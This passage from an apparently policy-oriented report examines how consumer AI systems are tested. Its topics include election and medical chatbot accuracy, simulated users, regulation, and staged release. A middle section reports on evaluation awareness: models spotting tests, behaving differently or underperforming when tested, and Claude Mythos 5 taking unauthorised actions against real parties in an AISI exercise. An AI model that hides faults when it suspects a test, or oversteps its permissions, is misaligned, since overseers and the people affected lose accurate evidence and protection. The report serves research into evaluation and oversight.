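The October figure in the table comes from a test done for Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit that Gardner founded. Researchers asked seven AI services about 63 close races, using questions from common Google searches. Besides the 13.9% of answers on voting logistics that were wrong or outdated, they found that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers about voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

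Anthropic questioned the result for Claude, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send questions to the model. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a consumer app may add its own system prompt, filters and election safeguards to the model. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may differ from what voters see for this reason. In October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now included voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. Anyone who tested only the underlying model could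 miss that improvement.

But the objection explains Claude's poor score only if the web version did clearly better, and the nonprofit says it did not. In the June study, 64% of the English answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were accurate and complete, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That does not settle the matter, because the researchers used the developer interface for both models.

Researchers could easily compare the two versions of Claude directly. They could put the same questions to the developer interface and the app on the same day, then have people grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the error rate was 33% through the developer interface and 20% in the app, about 180 questions to each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic could run this test itself and publish the answers.

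Errors in the developer version matter because they can reach the public through other companies' products. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) describes a test in which Meta's Llama 2 made up a service that let Californians vote by text message. A Meta spokesperson said that Llama 2 was a model for developers, not something the public would use for election questions. But the article points out that anyone could use it through chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe.

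Tools such as web search also change the product. A model's training ends well before polling day (Miyazaki and Thompson, *Inside AI’s election news diet*, 2026), so anything current has to come from web pages that the model finds and chooses. Those pages can be false. Wedgewood Polls published its first survey in June 2026 and admitted in October that it had been making up data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm's polls had appeared in AI answers about 15 races.

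A developer that finished testing in May could not have asked the model about Wedgewood. It could still have tested for the general weakness by adding an invented pollster to a closed copy of the web and checking whether the model trusted it. But the model might have been harder to fool in that test than on the real web, where major poll aggregators had also accepted Wedgewood's numbers.

### The product can change during the test

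States United had collected only a few days of answers in its second round when Google changed the product. In late January 2026, Google's AI answered election questions with summaries that averaged about 225 words. From around 2 February, many answers were only a list of links under a nine-word introduction, though the summaries came back on some days before disappearing again. Before the change, 55.6% of Google's answers mentioned an official state election website in their text, and afterwards none did because the summary text was missing.

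Spot checks suggested that Google was still writing summaries for other subjects. The researchers asked Google's AI for the reason and got an answer about accuracy, fewer hallucinations and making more money from AI search, but a model's explanation is weak evidence of its maker's motives. The change is well documented. A tester who finished in January would have described a product that many voters no longer saw in February.

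Updates can also remove faults, so an old test may make a product look worse than it now is. This may be one reason States United's error rates fell, although the second round also covered fewer states.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before the withdrawal. A six-month trial, which some experts in Britain's AI Airlock wanted as a minimum, would probably have spanned two of them. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so outside testers might not have known they needed to start again. A company can freeze one version for a trial, but it then needs a way to control changes after release.

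### What do developers and the law check before release?

Leading developers publish a system card with each major model to describe the tests they ran. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, includes a test for sycophancy, which the company had promised about three months earlier. It also covers health questions, hallucinations, deception, stereotypes, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

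Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed separate duties on makers of general-purpose models. Makers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, its maker must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

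A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models, has a significant effect on the European market and can spread widely. Makers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists four systemic risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

| Harm to consumers | Test in OpenAI's GPT-5 card | Among the four risks in the EU code? |
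|---|---|---|
| Injury from bad health advice | Yes, with simulated health conversations | No |
| Loss of privacy | Partly, through requests for personal data that the model should refuse | No |
| Financial loss from poor advice or overpriced products | No separate test | No |
| Unfair treatment | Partly, through questions about stereotypes | No |
| Deception and manipulation | Deception and sycophancy, but not pressure to buy things | Harmful manipulation |
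| Psychological harm and dependence | Self-harm, but no finished test of emotional dependence | No |

The card is more than a year old, and OpenAI has since extended its tests. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and more kinds of mental health emergency to its standard checks for new models. But these tests measure what a model writes, so OpenAI can't learn from them whether anyone stopped seeing friends or lost money by following the model's advice.

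Under the EU code, makers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. A sycophantic model with hundreds of millions of users might well count as a systemic risk, but a wrong registration deadline in one country probably would not. This gap is partly deliberate, because the Act regulates many consumer harms through the products that include a model. A company that uses a general-purpose system to rank job applicants can take on the duties of a maker of high-risk software. But if a jobseeker asks a chatbot whether to accept a job, no company has chosen that use, and nobody has to test it in advance.

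American state officials have asked for something closer to consumer protection. In December 2025, dozens of state and territorial attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other AI companies, asking them to test models before release for what they called "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They also asked the companies to let outside reviewers examine models before release and publish the results without company approval.

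The letter did not create a legal duty, although attorneys general can sue companies that break existing law. A test like the one they asked for might have stopped the GPT-4o update, and outside reviewers would have been less swayed by how much users liked it. But the attorneys general wrote eight months after the update, when the harm was already well known, and a letter about the next unexpected use would probably come just as late.

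### Would it be better to test the finished application?

The usual reply is that testers should examine the product people use and leave the model to its developer. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to the country's digital regulator, began trying this in February 2025 with the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built applications on generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

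The foundation argues that the amount of error people can tolerate depends on how a model is used, since a hospital can accept fewer mistakes than a shop's customer service. It adds that connecting a model to an organisation's data and systems creates more places where something can fail. A test of the model alone would not cover those connections.

The pilot's results, published in May 2025, were mostly about how to test. TechNode Global reported the organisers' finding that risks often depend on the industry, culture, language and organisation, and are hard to narrow down to a suitable set of tests. The organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, also reported that human experts had been essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results. This advice is useful, but a regulator can't use it to judge how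 much harm the testing prevented. Relying on experts also makes testing harder to scale up, because experienced nurses and debt advisers are in limited supply.

The organisers also wrote a starter kit of voluntary guidelines. At first it covered hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data and attacks by hostile users, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*. The April update to GPT-4o might have passed tests for all four, depending on what the testers considered undesirable.

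In July 2025, Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), the sandbox still connects companies with specialist testers, and is also meant to inform testing standards and help a market for such testing grow.

This approach suits the imaginary pharmacy chain well. Its chatbot has a known purpose, and the chain can limit it to answering questions about over-the-counter medicines. Pharmacists can then test the real app with its real instructions. The chain also avoids an argument about whether somebody tested the wrong interface.

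Application testing works much less well for a general assistant that a company sells directly to the public, because the finished application is nearly as broad as the model. OpenAI tested the April update in ChatGPT with real users, and the test supported the wrong decision. Application testing is also less practical when thousands of small companies build on one model. Each would have to find the same fault separately, and most could only work around it, since the developer controls the model.

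A developer could still use part of the method by picking out the uses where a mistake would do the most harm, such as medicines, debt, voting and emotional crises, and treating each one almost as a separate product. Each would have a written purpose, its own experts and results that the assistant must achieve before release. If the assistant fell short of those results for a particular use, it could send people to a better source.

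ChatGPT already did this for one question in States United's study. When researchers asked for the nearest polling place, it mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers, compared with 33.6% for other questions. Without the voter's address, it couldn't identify the nearest polling place itself.

A model can easily send people elsewhere too often. In the test for Innovating for the Public Good, 32% of the Spanish answers about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% of the English answers to the same questions. Gardner also reports that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish, so many voters who did get an answer would have had to check it in English.

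## Do models and people behave in a test as they do in ordinary use?

Even if testers choose the right uses to examine, their results can be misleading, because customers may use the system differently than the testers expected and the model may behave differently when it appears to be in a test. Researchers have evidence of both problems, though they know much more about some kinds of test than others.

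### Where medical advice gets lost

A team led by University of Oxford researchers studied whether chatbots help members of the public make medical decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

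In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 1,298 adults in the UK into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants imagined having a set of symptoms, decided what to do and named the conditions they had considered.

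When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

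| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Participant named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, 29 percentage points of the drop occurred because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 31 more because the participant did not pass on what the model had said. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later.

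Participants also struggled to pick out the models' correct suggestions. The models mentioned about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed about 1.3 conditions at the end, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random.

Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

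The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions, because an answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and longer lists were more likely to include one. The gap in choosing what to do was smaller and doesn't have this problem. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to type much.

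The study is still a serious warning to testers who rely on exam questions. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from a common medical benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

### Has the gap narrowed since 2024?

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, so its models are now old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with current models. Better medical knowledge alone would not necessarily help, because the 2024 models could already answer most of the questions correctly.

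In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers gave a symptom chatbot to 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms and randomly assigned each to one of five versions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user to get more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average.

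The interview did not need a fixed script. Versions that asked the standard questions from medical training included the right diagnosis among their top five about 78% of the time, compared with about 72% for versions that chose their own questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. A company could therefore get much of the benefit by instructing its chatbot to ask questions before answering, although some customers will give up on a long interview.

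The researchers scored the lists against diagnoses that 1,228 participants, about 9% of the total, reported receiving from a doctor or other health professional. Relying on these participants could have skewed the results towards unusual users, but they were similar to the rest in age, sex and weight. In a separate panel of 1,509 Americans, the chatbot's top five included the reported diagnosis 72.6% of the time.

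SymptomAI's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. But these doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the comparison tested how well they interpreted someone else's interview.

The study addresses the information that users fail to pass on to the chatbot. It does not show whether users then made better decisions, which is where the rest of the gap arose among the Oxford participants. A person may read a list with the right diagnosis in third place and worry about the first one instead. To find out whether the whole gap has narrowed, researchers would have to measure what people do after reading the answer.

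A large Chinese trial could help, but its results do not seem to have appeared yet. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared AI help with an ordinary internet search among 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025.

### Simulated users are too easy to please

Testing with people is slow, so many developers have another language model play the customer. The tester gives this model a description of a person and a problem, and the two models exchange messages until the simulated customer's request is met. A company can run thousands of these conversations overnight.

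Bean and colleagues reran their own scenarios with simulated patients in place of the participants, in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right response 57.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the real participants overall. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did.

The simulated patients' scores also barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult, so testers could not correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount, as they could if the simulation were always 15 points too optimistic. When the simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, people's rate of choosing the right response was typically only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no relationship to people's scores.

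The simulated patients were also too similar. Each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario ran ten times, and in 26 of them either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did.

*The Average Patient* (2026) offers a likely reason. A tester's description, such as "a 55-year-old woman with moderate depression", leaves out most of what makes her different from other patients, and the language model fills the gaps with what is typical. Two real patients with the same total score on a depression questionnaire may have quite different symptoms. One may hardly sleep but feel no guilt, while the other sleeps well but blames herself for everything. Simulated patients tended to have nearly every symptom at a middling level. Across 17 models, they varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total score. Larger models and better instructions helped but did not solve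 the problem. Giving the simulator a real patient's symptoms worked better.

Simulated customers outside medicine have similar faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same tasks. The simulators made the tasks easier for the AI agent and gave uniformly positive feedback, while the people expressed dissatisfaction when it was warranted. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users also write longer, tidier messages with fewer grammatical mistakes. A simulator trained on real users' messages behaved more like people.

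In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who did retail tasks with an AI agent. Tests with simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Using a different model to simulate the customer could change the agent's success rate by nine percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English, so a company that relied on them would learn least about how well its product works for customers it may already serve badly.

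*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a more encouraging study by Kirk and colleagues, in which people and their simulated twins showed similar trends. A simulation may therefore capture how a change affects people even when it gets their average behaviour wrong.

Tests with simulated users can also reveal faults worth fixing. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a test of medical chatbots on WhatsApp, in which simulated patients played down their symptoms. In one conversation, the chatbot correctly told the patient to seek emergency care, but withdrew this advice after the patient dismissed the symptom without giving any new medical information. Real people often say "it's probably nothing", so a developer should correct this fault without waiting for a trial to measure how often it happens. But if the test had revealed no such fault, the developer would have learned much less,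 because real patients might resist the advice in other ways.

### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

Even with perfectly realistic customers, the model may detect signs of a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers look for it by asking the model whether it is being tested, reading its reasoning or examining its internal calculations.

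The simplest method is to show a model the record of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this with 12 models and 746 records. For each model they chose up to five questions that worked well, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A record's score is

number of answers that mean "test" / number of questions asked.

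They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect one gets 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did better than that developer's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported results of up to 0.83 on a different set of records, and up to 0.95 for records of AI agents at work. The two studies also used different questions, so the figures can't establish how fast the ability is growing. The trend within each developer's models is better evidence.

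Asking a model whether it is in a test may itself suggest to the model that it is. The model might also answer dishonestly. And some of its success at spotting tests may come from recognising another model's writing style. Li and colleagues found that which model had written a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have made no difference.

Researchers can avoid the leading question by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and searching it for remarks about tests. Li and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of one set of runs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that the same model could often work out the precise purpose of an alignment test. Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose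 from 20% to 80% during training. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and mentioned it in 11% of interactions. Someone who relied only on the models' written responses would have concluded that test recognition had fallen, when it had risen.

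The third method needs access to the model's internal calculations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. As a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. The researchers subtracted the "evaluator" numbers from the "user" numbers and averaged the differences:

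direction = average of (numbers for "user" − numbers for "evaluator").

They could then measure how far any new prompt lay along this direction. At the best point inside each model, this measurement scored above 0.7, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, at separating real conversations from test questions. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the measurement was poor at predicting which answers did.

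Heidari and colleagues also altered the signal in four of the models by pushing the numbers along this direction. The models then made more remarks about being tested, which shows that the signal can affect what a model writes. However, very strong changes left one model producing empty answers.

### Does a model that recognises a test act differently?

None of these recognition scores measures how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. A model may behave differently or not, just as a driver who knows that the passenger is an examiner may drive more carefully or exactly as usual. Li and colleagues say that they measured the ability to spot tests and did not study whether models act on it.

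Researchers get better evidence by altering the model's internal signal that it is being tested, because they can keep the task the same and change only what the model appears to believe about it. Li and colleagues cite several groups, including Anthropic, that found such changes affected safety-related behaviour. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress the signal, it was behaving well partly because it recognised the test.

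How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model suspects a test during ordinary use as well. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model never causes harm when it suspects a test, and causes harm at rate q otherwise. It suspects a test in a share s of test cases and a share u of ordinary conversations. The testers then measure a harm rate of q(1 − s), while customers face a rate of q(1 − u). Customers' risk is therefore greater than the measured risk by a factor of

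(1 − u) / (1 − s).

If the model suspects a test in 80% of test cases and 10% of ordinary conversations, the factor is 4.5. The imaginary bank's 30,000 clean cases would rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 2,200, instead of 1 in 10,000. If the model suspected a test equally often in both settings, the test would not be misleading.

A model may also behave worse in a test. It might deliberately underperform, or do something harmful because it believes that no real people are affected. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

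*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned that real people were simulated, but on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A company should be equally slow to dismiss a bad result in a consumer test just because the model "knew it was only a test".

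When a model is highly aware that it is being tested, good results can be hard to use. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. That was sensible for an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. These tests often put the model in an odd situation, such as an office where it has a secret to keep and a chance to misuse it. The oddity reveals that the situation is a test, and the right behaviour is usually obvious.

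An ordinary consumer test may include a question that real customers also ask, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. Models can detect many such tests, as Li and colleagues found high detection scores across the types of benchmark they tried. But there is much less evidence that detecting a test changes the answers. If a model lacks information about the drug interaction, identifying the question as a likely test won't supply it, though the model might search for longer or add another warning.

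A model's awareness that it is being tested probably matters more for faults it can avoid by behaving differently, such as flattering the customer, recommending the expensive brand or pretending to have checked a source. A company can easily check for this by running the same cases twice, once with an added line saying the customer is real and once with a line saying the conversation is a test, and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, the test may not show how the model treats real customers. Matching answers don't rule out the problem, because the model may have ignored the added line and relied on other clues.

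### What would make tests more realistic?

Bean and colleagues recommend testing chatbots with a wide range of real users before offering them to the public for healthcare. The tests can use invented illnesses, so nobody has to rely on the chatbot for a real decision. They are also cheap. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, and data collection took less than eight weeks. A company would need about 800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in correct decisions from 43% to 50%. Paying them at the Oxford rate would cost £3,600. Recruiting people with little English or no experience of chatbots would cost more, but any company with the money to launch a medical chatbot could afford it.

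Testers can make the cases more realistic by using a tool like EvalDetectBench to find the ones that models most easily recognise as tests, and then rewriting them. They might remove the perfect grammar, add irrelevant details or let the customer change the subject. But a case that a model doesn't recognise as a test may be unlike what customers write, so somebody still has to compare the cases with real messages.

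Realistic tests become dangerous when the system can act as well as talk. An agent that books appointments behaves most naturally with a real calendar and internet connection, but it may then book real appointments. AISI deliberately left internet access on in its July test, which was its standard practice for such tests at the time but no longer is. A test can also harm outsiders if its isolation fails, as in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated that incident.

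Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did for its forecasts, lets testers use messages with people's real spelling, confusion and worry without affecting anyone's treatment, but it intrudes on privacy. A customer who tells the pharmacy chain's chatbot about an unwanted pregnancy may not want engineers to read the conversation, or the chain to store it for years of future tests. The chain should ask for consent separately from its general terms and let customers withdraw it.

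As in a live pilot, refusals also skew the sample. Suppose 5% of customers ask about sexual health, and 20% of them agree to share their conversations, compared with 40% of everyone else. These customers would then make up only about 2.6% of the test cases. Weighting can correct this only if the chain knows that the original share was 5%, and the chain learns nothing about questions that people refuse to share.

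Replacing personal details with placeholders protects customers, but a message to "[NAME]" about "[MEDICINE]" hardly looks like ordinary use. Invented names are better, provided the testers keep the drug and the dose accurate. Older replies in the conversation can also affect the result. Li and colleagues used a different model to rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, but how test-like the conversations seemed still depended on which family of models had written the originals. They suggest using conversations from the same family as the model under test, which is easy for a large developer but harder for a new one.

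A shadow test uses live questions, so the model has fewer artificial clues that it is being tested. Testers may learn, as TORTUS AI did, that a guardrail does little outside simulations. Privacy remains a concern, because the system processes people's data without helping them. A shadow test would have revealed the Oxford participants' incomplete first messages, but not their poor choices afterwards.

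Only a small live release can show how people act on an answer about their own illness. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Ferrera et al., 2026), 100 patients talked to Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. Safety supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The patients then saw a doctor, which limited the harm a wrong suggestion could do.

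These precautions are right for an early trial, but they limit what it can show. By the rule of three, 100 conversations without an intervention are compatible with a need to intervene in up to 3% of conversations. Patients who know that a doctor will see them within days may also take a chatbot's advice less seriously than someone using it alone at midnight. In the next trial, researchers could reduce supervision, starting with low-risk complaints, and contact every patient two weeks later to ask what they did and whether they got better.

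## What has to continue after release?

A test covers one version of a product, used by the participants for a few weeks or months. After release, new kinds of customers arrive, staff get used to the answers and engineers keep changing the software. Haris Shuaib, who runs the hospital monitoring company Newton's Tree, reports in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that AI performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the MHRA drew much the same conclusion from its Airlock.

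### Releasing a product in stages

The imaginary pharmacy chain expects about two million conversations a year with its chatbot, or 5,500 a day. Suppose the chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer in one conversation in 10,000, and the tests missed this fault. If the chain launches everywhere at once, about 16 customers get such an answer in the first month. If it gives only a tenth of its customers access that month, the number falls to one or two. The chance of at least one case is still about 80%, so the chain may well find the fault before it gives the other customers access.

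But this assumes that the chain hears about every harm. If it hears about only one in five, the chance of a warning falls to 28%, and the chain will probably expand the service with the fault still in it. A slow release therefore needs active checks, such as a pharmacist phoning some of the customers who asked about drug combinations. A very small first stage reveals only common faults. If the chain offered the service to 1% of customers for two weeks, its chance of seeing this fault would be about 7%.

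The chain should decide beforehand what will stop each stage, and it needs a fallback. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because it still had that version. A first release has no earlier version, so the chain has to send customers back to pharmacists. Participants in a February 2026 workshop, described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, warned that going back can be hard because staffing and routines change once people rely on a system.

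Britain plans to use staged release for medical AI. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that the MHRA had set up a year earlier, recommended authorising models in stages. A new model would start under close supervision and get a fuller authorisation after it had performed safely in real use. The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations in October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

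Discussing an earlier version of the idea, members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare cautioned that early access should not reduce a maker's duty to show that its system is safe and helps patients (*Summary minutes*, 2026). Much will depend on whether the MHRA sets a pass mark for each stage, which Utah did not do for Doctronic.

### Looking for harm after release

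Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection of evidence about a product's safety after release. Complaints are the cheapest evidence to collect, but customers who don't connect an injury with the product won't report it.

Britain strengthened its monitoring rules for medical devices with regulations made in 2024. But the MHRA found that the rules are still designed for performance that changes in noticeable steps, with an identifiable incident to prompt action. An AI system can get worse gradually without any such incident. Octopath, an Airlock tool that examines tissue slides for signs of cancer, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but this varied noticeably from week to week. Its maker attributed the variation to changes in the patients. A hospital could mistake an unusual week for a fault, or miss a real fault by looking only at the yearly average.

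Large samples create the opposite problem. With a million conversations before an update and a million after it, a rise in wrong opening hours from 2% to 2.05% would be statistically significant, but hardly anyone would care. The MHRA therefore recommends that makers give clinical as well as statistical reasons for the thresholds that trigger action. It also recommends monitoring particular groups where their results matter clinically. A tool for assessing skin cancer might look fine overall while getting worse for people with darker skin.

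All this costs money, and ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that regulating AI throughout its life raises barriers to new companies and concentrates the market. This is probably partly true, since a start-up can't spread the cost of a monitoring team over as many products as Philips can. But regulators can require more monitoring where the possible harm is greater. A chatbot that gives opening hours needs little more than a complaints form, whereas one that discusses drug doses needs somebody to look for injuries.

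Hospitals would also do some of the work. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants contracts between makers and healthcare providers to set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff aren't responsible for everything after the sale. The Airlock's third phase will focus on monitoring and on managing devices throughout their life (Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026)).

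### Agreeing on changes before making them

A maker of medical devices normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety. This works poorly for software that changes every few weeks. If the maker applies for authorisation each time, patients wait for improvements, and if it doesn't, the software they use gradually becomes different from the version that was approved.

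A predetermined change control plan deals with some of these changes in advance. The regulator reviews the plan along with the product, and the maker can later make the listed changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan. The American regulator, the FDA, proposed the idea for AI in 2019, and Congress gave it a basis in law in December 2022. The current advice is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which divides a plan into three parts:

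- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker expects to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, with the results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

If the pharmacy chain's chatbot were a medical device, part of its plan might look like this:

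| Planned change | Test before customers see it | Result needed | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a newly available over-the-counter medicine | 500 questions about it, half involving other drugs | No dangerous answer | The medicine is for a group the chatbot doesn't serve, such as young children |
| Reword the chatbot's standing instructions | 3,000 unseen high-risk questions | No dangerous answer, and at most 10% needless referrals | The chatbot starts answering questions it used to refer |
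| Retrain the emergency filter on messages in imperfect English | Separate sets of messages for each language group | Better for the target group and no worse for the others | The filter gets worse for any group |
| Move to the next version of the same language model | All of the above, then a two-week shadow test | All of the above | The model fails any test or comes from a different family |

In a 2024 draft that covers all kinds of device, the FDA advises makers to include in their plans "only a few, specific modifications" that they can verify, according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists changes that generally don't belong in a plan, including repairs after a safety problem or recall, new groups of patients and changes that may need new clinical data. Safety repairs are the changes patients need most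 urgently, but a recall means that the original evidence missed something, which is a good reason for the regulator to look again.

The limits aren't always clear. *Indeterminate Change* (FDA Law Blog, 2024) criticises the draft for listing as unsuitable a change involving hospital heart-rhythm alarms that seemed unlikely to add a new risk. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the final guidance for AI includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application. The guidance is only advice, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan loses the plan's protection.

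The previous version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends test data that were not used in training and that generally come from different places than the training data. It also describes a safeguard against gradual drift among the many American devices that reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the new one must match the version that the FDA originally authorised.

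The same safeguard is useful within a single product. Suppose a plan lets each update raise the share of wrong answers by up to 0.2 percentage points over the last version. Ten updates could double the share from 2% to 4%, even though each one passed. The chain should therefore compare each version with the one it originally tested. Participants in the MHRA's workshop strongly agreed that makers should track cumulative change, but they didn't settle how much change should trigger a new review.

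They also concluded that nobody can judge a change from its technical size alone. If a clinic stops having a doctor confirm an AI system's results, the software may be the same, but a mistake now reaches the patient. Participants thought a plan shouldn't include any change whose effects the maker can't monitor.

British law had no provisions for these plans during the Airlock's second round. The government has since published draft regulations, which Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) calls the biggest overhaul in years of the rules devices must meet before sale in Britain. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* says that, under the draft, a maker can use a plan only after an approved body (an organisation that certifies medical devices in Britain) has approved it.

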